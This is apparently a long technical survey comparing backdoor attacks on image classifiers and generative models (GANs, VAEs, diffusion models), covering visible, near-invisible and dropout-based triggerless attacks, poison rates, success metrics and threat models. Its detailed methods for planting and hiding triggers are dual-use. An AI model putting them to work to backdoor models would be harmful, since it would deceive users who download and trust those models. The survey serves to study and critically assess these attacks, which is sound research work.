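# Backdoor attacks on deep generative models compared: visible triggers, pixel perturbations and triggerless attacks

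## What a backdoor in a generative model is

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in the network's input. An attacker plants it by tampering with the training or with the finished weights, the numbers that training has set. The result the attacker wants the trigger to produce is the target. Most early research concerned classifiers, networks that assign a label to an input. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that read ordinary signs about as well as one without a backdoor, but labelled about 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them.

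A deep generative model produces new samples, such as images, that resemble its training data. Its generator turns an input into a sample rather than a label, so a backdoor changes what samples it produces. In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) built an image generator that takes a list of random numbers as input. Setting the last number to −100 makes the generator produce a kind of image the attacker chose.

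The two attacks have the same outline, but their triggers go in very different places. Anyone with a sticker can alter a street sign, whereas someone has to insert the −100 into a list of random numbers that software normally draws without anybody looking. What a trigger can be, and who can supply it, therefore depends on what the model takes as input, which differs between the main families of generative model.

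### How the models turn an input into an output

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses an image x into a short list of numbers called the latent vector, and a decoder network, which rebuilds an image x′ from that vector. Training reduces the difference between x and x′. Whoever wants an image processed supplies the input; Salem and colleagues mention anomaly and fraud detection as uses. Because the input is an image, the trigger can be a patch in it, as with an image classifier.

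The variational autoencoder, or VAE, replaces the single latent vector with a probability distribution. In the version that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, worked out as an example, the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent number, and the decoder receives z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution. Training maximises

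E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards a faithful reconstruction of x. The second penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution q(z|x) and a fixed standard normal distribution p(z). This penalty keeps the latent vectors of real images in the region where random draws from p(z) usually fall. After training, the VAE can reconstruct an image supplied by a user, or it can generate a new image without the encoder by decoding a vector z that a random number generator draws from p(z).

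A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has no encoder at all. In the design of Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, a generator G maps latent noise z to an image G(z). A second network, the discriminator D, receives real and generated images and estimates the probability that an image is real. Both train on one objective, in opposite directions:

min_G max_D E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

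The first average is over real images x and the second is over noise z. Updates to D raise the total by moving its estimate towards 1 for real images and towards 0 for generated ones. Updates to G lower the total by moving G(z) towards images that D rates as real. In the ideal solution, G reproduces the distribution of the training data and D outputs ½ everywhere. In practice, early samples are so poor that D rejects them with high confidence, and *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) notes that training works better if G maximises log D(G(z)) instead. Only G is used after training. Its noise comes from the random number generator of whoever runs it, and it sometimes also takes a label that the user chooses.

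A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Its forward process, which involves no learning, mixes a training image x_0 with more and more noise over T steps. If β_t is the variance of the noise that step t adds, and ā_t is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to that step, then the noisy image at any step has a closed form:

x_t = √ā_t · x_0 + √(1 − ā_t) · ε.

Here ε is standard normal noise and ā_t is the share of signal variance left at step t. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps, with β_t rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. This makes ā_T roughly 0.00004, so the last image, x_T, is almost pure noise. During training, the network receives x_t and the step number and predicts ε, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate an image, the software draws x_T from a standard normal distribution and works backwards.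 Each step subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise, and every step except the last adds a little fresh noise.

A diffusion model's starting noise has the same dimensions as an image, so a trigger placed in it can be a picture. In ordinary generation, a random number generator supplies that noise. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) point out in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* that diffusion models also clean up blurred pictures and fill in missing parts. In those uses, a person supplies the starting image.

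Text-to-image models take a second input, the prompt. A text encoder converts the words into vectors, and the denoising network uses these through cross-attention layers, which let the text steer each part of the image. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, describe this as a constraint on the denoising network. An attacker could place a trigger in either the prompt, which usually comes from a person, or the starting noise, which usually comes from the software. Chou and colleagues cite an attack that alters only the text encoder and leaves the diffusion model clean.

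### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker controls

Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, put the attacker's aims into a form general enough for most of these models. Suppose that the software draws inputs from a distribution P_sample, and that an honest generator turns them into outputs distributed like the training data, P_data. The attacker chooses a distribution of triggers, P_trigger, and a distribution of targets, P_target, and wants a generator with two properties:

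- Target fidelity: inputs from P_trigger give outputs distributed as P_target.
- Normal behaviour otherwise: inputs from P_sample give outputs distributed as P_data.

Chou and colleagues call the first property specificity and the second utility. The target can be one fixed image or a whole class of outputs, and it can be close to the ordinary data. Rawat and colleagues give the crude example of a cartoon generator that produces offensive images. They also consider a generator of anonymised records that releases real personal information when triggered, which nobody would notice by glancing at one sample.

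An attacker needs the second property because users test the models they receive. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the user measures a classifier's accuracy on held-out images and rejects the model if the accuracy is too low. In Chou and colleagues' scenario, the user computes an image-quality score and compares it with the advertised one. A backdoored model can pass either test because no test input contains the trigger.

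A threat model defines what the attacker can control. Four kinds of access matter for generative models, and the most limited is access to the training data. Large diffusion models learn from data collected from many open sources, which Truong and colleagues give as one reason they are vulnerable, since the data may already contain poisoned examples. An attacker with only this access can alter or add examples but cannot change the training code.

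Access to the training process gives an attacker much more power, because they can change the loss function and the learning rate as well as the data. Chou and colleagues assume this level of access. *TERD* (2024), a paper on defences, attributes the same assumption to the main earlier attacks on diffusion models.

The third kind of access is to the released weights. An attacker downloads a clean public model, modifies it and publishes the result under a plausible description. Rawat and colleagues argue that this route is attractive because training takes so much computation. StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces, took up to 40 days of GPU time to train, so many firms will download such a model instead of building one. Corrupting a finished model also takes fewer resources than training one and may require no training data. This kind of access overlaps with the previous one, since a person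 who fine-tunes a public model also controls a training process. The difference is whether the attacker took part in the original training.

The last kind of access is to the input at generation. Rawat and colleagues distinguish full control of the latent noise, control of some of its elements, control or knowledge of the random seed (the number from which software computes its "random" draws), and no control. This access is easy to overlook because getting it usually takes little effort when the target is a classifier. With a generator, an attacker may plant a backdoor but have no way to trigger it, because the victim's own software draws the noise.

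Rawat and colleagues give two answers to this difficulty. First, an attacker who knows or guesses the seed can work out which noise vector will come up and make that vector the trigger. This mechanism is definite, but knowing or guessing the seed is a demanding condition. Second, they argue that the mere possibility of a bad output does damage. They expect that a compliance officer who learned that a model could produce illegal images would shut it down at once and order a review of everything built with it. They support this forecast with reasoning but no actual case. The difficulty is smaller for text-to-image models, because people write prompts, copy them and pass them on.

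### How researchers measure an attack

The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added. Papers calculate it differently. Chou and colleagues set aside a percentage of the training set for poisoning and keep the rest clean. Gu and colleagues add triggered copies of some images to the complete set, so a nominal 10% is about 9% of the enlarged set. *PureDiffusion* (2024) gives 5 to 20% as the range for backdoor attacks on diffusion models. An attack with a low poison rate can still require control over training. The method of Chou and colleagues works at 5% in most of their settings, but it also changes the loss for the poisoned examples, so someone who could only add altered images to a public dataset could not carry it out.

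Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that give the attacker's result. For a classifier f, a trigger function T and a target label y, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that f(T(x)) = y for a test image x. A generator outputs an image rather than a label, so researchers must first decide what counts as a success, for instance an error below some threshold or the verdict of a separate classifier. Two papers with different tests can therefore report the same percentage for attacks of quite different quality.

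Where the target is one fixed image, mean squared error (MSE) avoids that decision. It is the average over all n pixel values of the squared difference between the generated image ŷ and the target y:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (ŷ_i − y_i)².

A lower value is better for the attacker. Chou and colleagues average it over 10,000 triggered noise images. The same mismatch gives a value four times as large when pixels are scaled from −1 to 1 as when they are scaled from 0 to 1.

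MSE is useless when the target is a whole class of images, or when the question is whether ordinary outputs still look right, since there is no single correct picture to compare with. For these purposes most papers use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network called Inception converts each image into a list of features. The calculation then fits a normal distribution to the features of the real images, with mean μ_r and covariance Σ_r, and another to those of the generated images, with μ_g and Σ_g:

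FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½).

A lower FID means the two sets of images are more alike. Salem and colleagues use it for both of the attacker's aims, comparing ordinary outputs with ordinary data and triggered outputs with the target data, so readers have to check which images were compared. The score also depends on the reference images. Ho and colleagues report an FID of 3.17 for their model against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. Differences of a point or two between papers may therefore come from the protocol alone, so it is safer to compare a clean and a backdoored model in the same paper.

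### Visible to whom, and where?

Research on classifiers sorts triggers partly by how conspicuous they are. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues covers patches and stickers, faint blended patterns, natural accessories such as glasses, and slight geometric distortions of the whole image. Calling a trigger visible or invisible makes sense if somebody looks at the input image, but with a generator, often nobody does.

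The best-known trigger of Chou and colleagues is a picture of a pair of eyeglasses, which anyone would recognise. To activate the backdoor, the attacker gives the model starting noise whose mean is the eyeglasses picture instead of zero. *TooBad* (2026) describes the ready-made trigger pictures of earlier diffusion attacks, such as a stop sign, as human-visible, and replaces them with an optimised pattern blended across the whole image. This change could matter if an engineer inspects the poisoned training images or logs the model's inputs, but it makes no difference to a customer who only requests and receives images, because the customer never sees the starting noise.

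The usual sense of "visible" doesn't apply to the −100 trigger of Salem and colleagues, because there is no picture in which to see it. Yet a one-line check on the range of the noise would catch it, since a standard normal draw lands more than 6 away from zero only about twice in a billion times. The opposite can happen with text. Anyone can read a prompt, but a letter from another alphabet may look identical to a Latin one on the screen while the software treats it as a different character.

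A claim of stealth therefore has to specify whether the attack is hard to detect in the training data, the trigger, the ordinary outputs or the weights. An attack can be hard to detect in one of these and easy to detect in another, and good FID scores are evidence only about the ordinary outputs. The term "triggerless" needs the same care because papers use it for several different mechanisms. None of them adds a pattern to the input, but an inspector can still examine the data, the outputs and the weights.

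## Classifier experiments with visible, near-invisible and triggerless attacks

Researchers developed most backdoor techniques on image classifiers, where successful attacks are easy to count. A backdoor can respond to a clearly visible pattern, a pixel change that is hard to see, or an event inside the network that does not alter the image. Experiments on all three types of attack also measure accuracy on ordinary images.

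### Visible triggers

Most later attacks are based on the BadNets method of Gu and colleagues. The attacker copies some training images, adds a trigger to the copies, gives them the target label and puts them in the training set. The network learns its ordinary task from the original images, but the copies teach it to predict the target label whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the image shows.

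Before their street-sign experiments, Gu and colleagues tested a backdoor on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. That corner is dark in every original image, so an ordinary digit can't set off the backdoor. They tested all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, never exceeded 0.09%, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the trigger made the network label every digit as the next one up, so the network still had to recognise the digit. Error on triggered images averaged 0.56%, and error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without a backdoor. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set.

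The results on street signs were more mixed. With the yellow square as trigger, average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the clean network. A sticker of a bomb worked better as a trigger, turning 94.2% of stop signs into speed-limit signs, but it lowered average clean accuracy to 87.1%. Most of that loss came from real speed-limit signs, where accuracy dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer who checked each class separately could well have noticed this drop.

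Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives when the network is adapted to a new task. They kept the early layers of a backdoored US sign classifier and retrained the final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. Certain neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present. When they multiplied these neurons' input weights by 20 before release, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The backdoor survived, but by a lower standard, because the trigger only had to cause errors and not a particular label.

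In all of this the attacker runs the training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, allowed the attacker much less: no knowledge of the network or of its training data, and only the chance to slip in a small number of images. Their victim was a face recognition system trained on a dataset of roughly 600,000 images of 1,283 people. One of their triggers is a whole picture k, which the attacker blends into a photograph x:

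x′ = αk + (1 − α)x.

The blend ratio α sets how strongly the trigger picture shows. An attacker can use a small α in the poisoned training images, which somebody may inspect, and a larger one later to make the trigger more reliable. With a pattern of random noise as k, Chen and colleagues inserted 115 images at α = 0.2, about 0.02% of the dataset. The attack then succeeded on 97.4% of photographs triggered at α = 0.5, but on only 53.7% at α = 0.2. These rates are on the strict side, because a prediction of the attacker's label counted only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85. Clean accuracy was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for the clean network.

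A blended picture is awkward to use in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also tried glasses. They blended the glasses faintly into the training photographs and showed them at full strength when attacking. With 57 poisoned images, the success rate was above 90% for medium or large purple sunglasses but only 7.25% for large black-framed reading glasses, perhaps because thin frames cover less of the face. With 577 poisoned images, the rate exceeded 90% for all the glasses. The often-quoted figure of about 50 images for this attack therefore applies only to well-chosen triggers.

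Attacks with real glasses were harder still. Five people posed in them from five angles. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images, half of them real photographs, were enough for the attack to succeed every time for two of the five people. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images. In a later survey, Abbasi and colleagues similarly report that physical objects make effective triggers under many conditions but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

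A fixed trigger is vulnerable because anyone who has one triggered image can extract the pattern and use it to retrain the network. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) therefore varies both the pattern and its position. In the simplest version, the Random Backdoor, software picks random pixel values for each trigger and puts the patch in a random place from a set the attacker has chosen. No single pattern recurs, so the classifier presumably learns to react to a patch of noise in those places. If the attacker wants several target labels, each label needs its own set of places.

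A second version replaces the random draw with a small generator, the Backdoor Generating Network, which turns noise into triggers and trains jointly with the classifier. A third, conditional version also gives the generator the target label, so triggers for different labels can appear in the same places. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, all three versions had a success rate of about 100%. Clean accuracy was 92.0 to 92.1%, compared with 92.4% without a backdoor. The Random Backdoor needs only poisoned training data, whereas joint training requires control of the training process.

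Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, tie each trigger to one image. Their generator g receives the image x and produces a pattern for it, and the aim is that this pattern should do nothing on any other image. Two additions to the usual recipe bring this about. The first is a diversity loss,

‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖,

which grows when two different images x and x′ get similar triggers. The second is a new kind of training example. About 10% of the images in training carry their own trigger and the target label, as in any backdoor attack. Another 10% carry a trigger made for a different image and keep their true label, so the classifier learns to ignore a trigger that doesn't match.

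On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded on 99.3% of triggered test images, with 94.7% accuracy on clean ones. Accuracy fell to 88.2% when the test images carried each other's triggers. On German traffic signs, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of triggered images, with accuracy of 99.3% on clean images and 96.8% on images with mismatched triggers. Both additions were necessary. Without the mismatched examples, accuracy under another image's trigger fell to around 10%, which means that any trigger worked on any image. Without the diversity loss, the generator produced one pattern for every image, and the classifier could not learn at all because that pattern came with the true label in some examples and the target label in others.

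A varying trigger can still be easy to see. Nguyen and Tran describe their patterns as unnatural and leave it to future work to make them harder to see.

### Perturbations that are hard to see

A classifier combines information from the whole image, so many tiny changes can add up to a clear signal even if no single change is visible. *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (Liao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) describes two triggers that work this way. It is an early version of work that later papers cite as Zhong et al. (2020). The first trigger is a regular pattern that slightly brightens the same small regions across every image. For the second, the attacker uses a classifier to compute a small change that pushes images of one class to the border of another. A No Entry sign with such a change looks normal to a person, but the backdoored network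 classifies it as Ahead Only.

An attacker who cannot see the victim's network can compute the trigger on a substitute trained on similar data. Liao and colleagues report success rates above 90%, with about 1% of the training data poisoned and less than 1% lost in accuracy, even when the attacker knows neither the network nor its data. However, the computed trigger is less general than a BadNets sticker because it is made for one pair of classes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) add in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* that it takes a lot of computation to produce.

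Shaofeng Li and colleagues (2020) designed two further triggers, which Wang and colleagues describe. The first uses steganography, which hides messages in innocent-looking data. The attacker converts a text string to binary and writes it into the least significant bits of the pixel values, so that no value changes by more than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The second uses regularisation, which here means limiting the size of the trigger. The attacker picks some neurons near the end of the network and searches for a pattern that excites them strongly, while shrinking the pattern until it is too weak to see. Wang and colleagues point out that the steganographic trigger is fragile, because a defender can overwrite the lowest bits with random values without visibly changing the picture.

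Wang and colleagues returned to a simpler trigger, a random pattern of small increases and decreases in pixel values across the image, identical for every picture. The attack had a success rate of nearly 100% on digits, small photographs and Belgian traffic signs, and lowered accuracy by up to 2.4 points. They also derive that such a trigger becomes more effective as image resolution rises.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) creates a faint trigger that differs for each image by training an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder hides a short string, such as the name of the target label, in an image while changing its appearance as little as possible. Training the decoder to read the string back forces the encoder to leave a recoverable trace. The attacker then runs 10% of the classifier's training images through the encoder, gives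 them the target label and hands the dataset to the victim, who trains normally. Unlike Nguyen and Tran's attack, this one needs no control over training.

Under identical conditions, Li and colleagues compared their trigger with a BadNets-style white square and with the same square blended in at 10% strength. They used 200 object classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the faces of 100 people. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how close the altered image is to the original, and higher values mean closer.

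| Trigger | Objects: clean accuracy (%) | Objects: success (%) | Faces: clean accuracy (%) | Faces: success (%) | PSNR, objects (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 0.1 | – |
| White square | 85.9 | 99.7 | 96.0 | 100 | 25.6 |
| Blended square | 85.1 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 99.1 | 45.8 |
| Encoder-decoder | 85.5 | 99.5 | 96.5 | 100 | 27.2 |

The hidden string works about as well as the white square, and it still succeeded more than 95% of the time with 2% of the data poisoned. Its invisibility is more debatable. By PSNR, images with the hidden string are only slightly closer to the originals than images with the white square, and much further away than images with the blended square. Li and colleagues respond that their images look natural, whereas the blended square is still obvious on a dark background. PSNR also averages the change over the whole picture, so a square covering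 less than 1% of it can score well despite being easy to see. A claim that a trigger is invisible therefore needs support from both PSNR and visual inspection.

A trigger meant for one image sometimes works on others. On the object photographs, a trigger made for a different picture succeeded only 23.3% of the time, as intended. On faces it succeeded 98.1% of the time, so the attack behaved almost as though it had a single trigger for all faces. Li and colleagues suspect this is because faces resemble one another.

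Li and colleagues' encoder, Nguyen and Tran's generator and the Backdoor Generating Network are all generative networks, but the attacker uses them only to make triggers, and the backdoor goes into a classifier. In a different attack, perturbations from an encoder-decoder can be added to the training data of a GAN, and the GAN is the target.

### Attacks that add nothing to the input

An attacker can use a particular image as the trigger instead of adding a pattern. Chen and colleagues took a photograph of one person, made five copies with slight random noise and labelled them as somebody else. In all ten repetitions of the experiment, the trained network gave the wrong name to the original and to all 20 new noisy copies. The noise changed each pixel value by at most 5 out of 255, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a new photograph of the same person. The attacker also still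 has to give the network the chosen picture.

Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020), in *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, removed that last condition. Their attack works with any input because the signal comes from dropout. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off random neurons at each step so that the network does not depend on a few of them. It is normally turned off after training.

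The attacker first chooses one or more target neurons. Most of the training is ordinary, with random dropout and true labels, but for a random subset of the training batches the attacker switches off exactly the target neurons and replaces the true labels with the target label. The network learns to give the target label whenever those neurons are off. The attacker leaves dropout on at a low rate at prediction time, so the backdoor activates when dropout happens to switch off the target neurons. The attack doesn't require changing any training images.

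If each neuron drops out with probability R, and there are N target neurons in one layer, all of them drop out together with probability

p = R^N.

At R = 0.1, a single target neuron activates the backdoor in 1 query out of 10, two neurons in 1 out of 100, and three in 1 out of 1,000. When the target neurons are in several layers, the activation probability p is the product of the layers' probabilities. The chance of at least one activation in q queries is 1 − (1 − p)^q.

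A backdoor that activates once in ten queries would soon attract attention, and a dropout rate of 0.1 also disrupts ordinary predictions. For their main experiment, Salem and colleagues used one target neuron and a dropout rate of 0.001, so the backdoor activated once in 1,000 queries on average. They queried the network 5,000 times with each test image and counted the attack as successful if the target label appeared at least once. By that standard, the attack succeeded on almost 100% of images in all three datasets. Accuracy was 99% on MNIST, 92% on CIFAR-10 and 67% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, which was 0.2, 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points lower than for clean networks.

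The measured success rates fit the formula well after adjusting for how successes were counted. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was about 46% after 500 queries, 80% after 1,500 and 92% after 2,500, compared with 39%, 78% and 92% from the formula. The test appears to include every image, so the tenth of CIFAR-10 already in the target class counts as successes even without a backdoor. Including those images raises the predictions to roughly 45%, 80% and 93%.

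The same effect may explain why Salem and colleagues measured 15% success in 5,000 queries on CelebA with 50 target neurons and a dropout rate of 0.1, where the ideal probability is 1 in 10^50. They warn in general that the formula is only a guideline, because training has its own random effects and layers differ in their influence on the output.

A success rate near 100% means much less for the dropout attack than for a sticker. A BadNets trigger works on the first attempt more than 90% of the time. If the dropout attack activates once in 1,000 queries, a face lock that allows five attempts would open in about one of every 200 sets of five. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is probabilistic and that the attacker cannot easily control when it succeeds. It also activates for ordinary users at the same rate as for the attacker.

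They propose a remedy that requires a more capable attacker, who fixes the random seed in the network and counts the queries. This attacker can predict which query will activate the backdoor and needs only that one. But this works only if the attacker can also count everyone else's queries.

Dropout at prediction leaves another kind of trace, because repeating a query can change the answer when other neurons drop out, even if the target neurons stay on. On CelebA, only 78% of the images kept the same label over 5,000 queries, excluding queries that activated the backdoor. When Salem and colleagues raised the dropout rate to 0.1 with one target neuron, the share was at most 35%. Using fewer target neurons or a higher dropout rate makes the attack quicker but the ordinary outputs more erratic, so the attacker has to trade speed against stealth.

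### What the attacks require of the victim

All these attacks make a network give one label in place of another, so they presuppose a label to redirect, which a generator of images does not output. Their other requirements differ:

- **Visible triggers** need an input that the attacker can alter while the model is in use. A physical object is enough for a fixed trigger, provided that the camera gets a good view of it. Triggers computed from the image itself also require the attacker to run a generator on each picture before the victim's model receives it.
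- **Pixel perturbations** need an alterable input as well, and in practice a digital one. As Salem and colleagues note in the dropout paper, hiding a trigger from view in the physical world would mean interfering with the signal on its way to the model.
- **The dropout attack** accepts any input but needs dropout to stay on at prediction. The attacker must also control the training and be able to send many queries, or else know the seed and the number of queries so far. A victim who loads the weights into software that turns dropout off, as most software does, will never activate the backdoor.

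## Theoretical reasons why classifier attacks do not carry over unchanged

Classifier attacks depend on a label the attacker can redirect, an input image that can carry a trigger, or dropout that stays on at prediction. A generator that turns noise into images usually has none of these. Researchers often conclude that classifier attacks cannot work on generative models, which may mean either that an attack is impossible or that it needs a new design.

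Trigger optimisation, for example, could be adapted to diffusion models with a new design. On a classifier, an attacker can improve a trigger by calculating how each pixel affects the target label, which takes one pass through the network. According to *TooBad*, such techniques do not apply directly to diffusion models, which may run their network thousands of times to make one image. *TooBad* instead adjusts the trigger until a clean diffusion model, partway through denoising, produces something close to the target image with a matching amount of noise. It also mentions an earlier attack on diffusion models that took its trigger from an ordinary image classifier, so a new design was not always necessary.

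### No label to flip

A classifier trains on images x paired with labels y and learns p(y|x), the probability of each label for a given image. Poisoned examples change this estimate for images with the trigger and leave it almost the same for the rest.

An unconditional generator, which takes nothing but noise, learns from images alone. It estimates p(x), the distribution of the whole training set. The dataset contains no noise vectors, because the training software draws them as it goes, so someone who can only add images has no input to pair with a target. If this attacker adds p target images to n clean ones, a generator that learns the enlarged set perfectly will draw its outputs from the mixture

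p/(p+n) · P_target + n/(p+n) · P_data.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If an attacker adds 5,556 pictures of a devil's face, the target that Rawat and colleagues used in most of their experiments, these pictures make up 10% of the enlarged training set (5,556/55,556). About one output in ten then shows a devil's face without any trigger. A user who looks at 64 samples can expect to see about six devil's faces and has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing none.

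If the attacker added only 50 target images, about one output in a thousand would show the target. A user who generates 10,000 images to compute an FID would still get about ten of these, and the attacker still could not control when they appear. The generator may also fail to learn such a rare image. Rawat and colleagues needed a share of at least 10% for reasonable target fidelity, but this much poisoned data made the attack hard to hide and destabilised training. Most of their experiments used small GANs, so the 10% is not a general threshold.

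Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Threats in the Data*, report that mixed data also fail to achieve both of the attacker's aims in StyleGAN3, a later version of StyleGAN. Their source is Rawat and colleagues, who used a different method to attack StyleGAN, so the report adds little independent evidence. Yang and colleagues instead hide a string in every training image, which makes n zero and the target share 1 in the formula. This removes the conflict between clean and poisoned images, but every output then comes from the altered distribution, so there is no separate ordinary behaviour for a trigger to interrupt.

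An attacker who controls training can supply the missing input-output pairs. Salem and colleagues add a second discriminator, which compares real target images with the generator's outputs for noise that contains the trigger. Rawat and colleagues add a penalty for the squared difference between the target and the generator's output at a chosen noise vector. Each method ties particular inputs to particular outputs, as a false label does in a classifier. A backdoor is therefore possible without labels, but the attacker needs access to the training process or the weights, because access to the dataset is no longer enough.

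Text-to-image models are different because their training images come with captions. According to *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, most existing attacks on these models insert images with mismatched captions into the training data. Unlike in a classifier, the image is the output rather than the input. But the training data still consists of pairs, so an attacker can pair a trigger phrase with a target image without changing the training code.

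### No image to stamp

An unconditional generator takes only noise as input, so an attacker can put the trigger in the noise instead of in a picture, as Salem and colleagues do with the value −100. But the victim's software draws that noise, so the attacker also needs a way to get the trigger into it.

A threat model borrowed from classifiers can assume an input that the generator does not accept. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the finished model with any image, and they write the attack's objective with an image as the generator's input. But StyleGAN3 takes noise as input, as it does in their own training equations, so this attacker could not submit an image.

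Rawat and colleagues distinguish four levels of control over the noise, which allow very different attacks. An attacker with full control, who might be an insider at the victim's company, can use any trigger. The −100 trigger requires control of only one value. An attacker who only knows the random seed cannot insert an unusual value and has to use a vector that the victim's software will draw anyway, say for the hundredth image. Rawat and colleagues add that the attacker can improve the odds by publishing sample code that sets the seed, as StyleGAN's sample code does. The victim would still have to run that code and draw the vectors in the expected order. An attacker with no control and no knowledge of the seed cannot activate the backdoor.

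Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO-Diffusion*, consider this last case the realistic one. They argue that an attacker cannot reach the starting noise of a model on someone else's machine, so attacks that rely on it have "little practical value", however well hidden the trigger is. They think a realistic backdoor has to activate in normal use, at a rate the attacker can set, and they designed their own attack to do so.

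This objection holds when the attacker is remote and the seed is truly random. Published success rates near 100% do not refute it, because researchers measure them on noise that already contains the trigger. The objection does not hold when the victim runs the attacker's sample code, because the attacker then knows the noise without access to the machine. It also does not apply when a person supplies the input.

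Rawat and colleagues answer that the mere possibility of a harmful output does damage. They give the example of a company that uses a generator to make extra training data for other models. If the company later learned of the backdoor, it would have to show that no target image had entered that data. If it couldn't, it might have to scrap everything it had built with the generator and notify its customers.

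Aiken and colleagues imagine the same kind of victim, a user who downloads a generator to enlarge a dataset, but their concern is bad images that get into the data. The damage Rawat and colleagues describe happens only if somebody discovers the backdoor. A backdoor that stays hidden and never activates does the victim no harm, so an attacker who wanted to cause a scandal would eventually have to reveal it. The reply from Rawat and colleagues gives companies a good reason to inspect the models they download, but it offers little to an attacker who wants the victim's software to produce a particular image.

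### How rare a trigger in the noise has to be

Rawat and colleagues also state two general results about triggers in the noise. Both use a distribution's support, roughly the region where its values can fall.

The first of Proposition 1's two parts is that there must be at least as many possible triggers as possible targets. A generator gives one output for each noise vector, so each trigger can produce only one image. An attacker who wants infinitely many different images needs infinitely many triggers. In one experiment, Rawat and colleagues obtained them by fixing the first 50 of 100 noise values at zero and drawing the other 50 at random.

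The second part applies when the targets lie entirely outside the ordinary data, like devils' faces among handwritten digits. If every trigger produces a target and ordinary sampling hits a trigger with probability q, then at least a share q of ordinary outputs lies outside the ordinary data. Perfectly normal behaviour allows no such outputs, so q must be zero. Data poisoning breaks this condition, because a target share of 10% means that 10% of ordinary noise leads to a target.

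A trigger can have zero probability and still look ordinary. A normal distribution spreads its probability over a continuous range, so any single vector has probability zero, including the one the software draws next. A known seed can therefore activate a backdoor that satisfies Proposition 1. The 50 zeros also satisfy it, since a random draw never gives exactly zero 50 times in a row.

The condition disappears when targets resemble ordinary outputs. In one experiment, Salem and colleagues chose the digits 0 to 4 as the target for a generator of all ten digits, so a 3 would be unsurprising even in an ordinary draw.

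Proposition 1 concerns perfect attacks, and real ones can come close without meeting its conditions. If the trigger is a picture r added to the starting noise, like Chou and colleagues' eyeglasses, the shifted distribution covers the same space as the ordinary one, so target fidelity and normal behaviour cannot both be perfect. How much this matters depends on the strength of the trigger. If missed triggers and false alarms are equally common, no model can keep either error rate below

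Φ(−‖r‖/2),

where ‖r‖ is the length of r as a vector and Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a. The starting noise for a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. A trigger that shifts each of them by 0.2 has a length of about 11, which makes the minimum error about 1.5 in 100 million. With a shift of 0.05, the length is about 2.8 and the minimum error about 8%. A very faint shift in the starting noise therefore comes at a price, because the backdoor must either miss some triggers or activate without them.

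Proposition 2 concerns ordinary noise that falls close to a trigger. It has four conditions:

- The triggers lie within the support of the ordinary noise.
- Every target differs from every ordinary image by at least some distance ε greater than zero.
- The generator is continuous, so a small enough change in the noise makes only a small change in the image.
- Every trigger does produce a target.

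If all four hold, ordinary sampling has a nonzero probability of producing an image outside the ordinary data. Rawat and colleagues call this the detection probability. Continuity gives each trigger a small neighbourhood in which every output is less than ε away from a target, and none of these outputs can be an ordinary image. Because the trigger lies within the support of the ordinary noise, random draws have some chance of landing in that neighbourhood.

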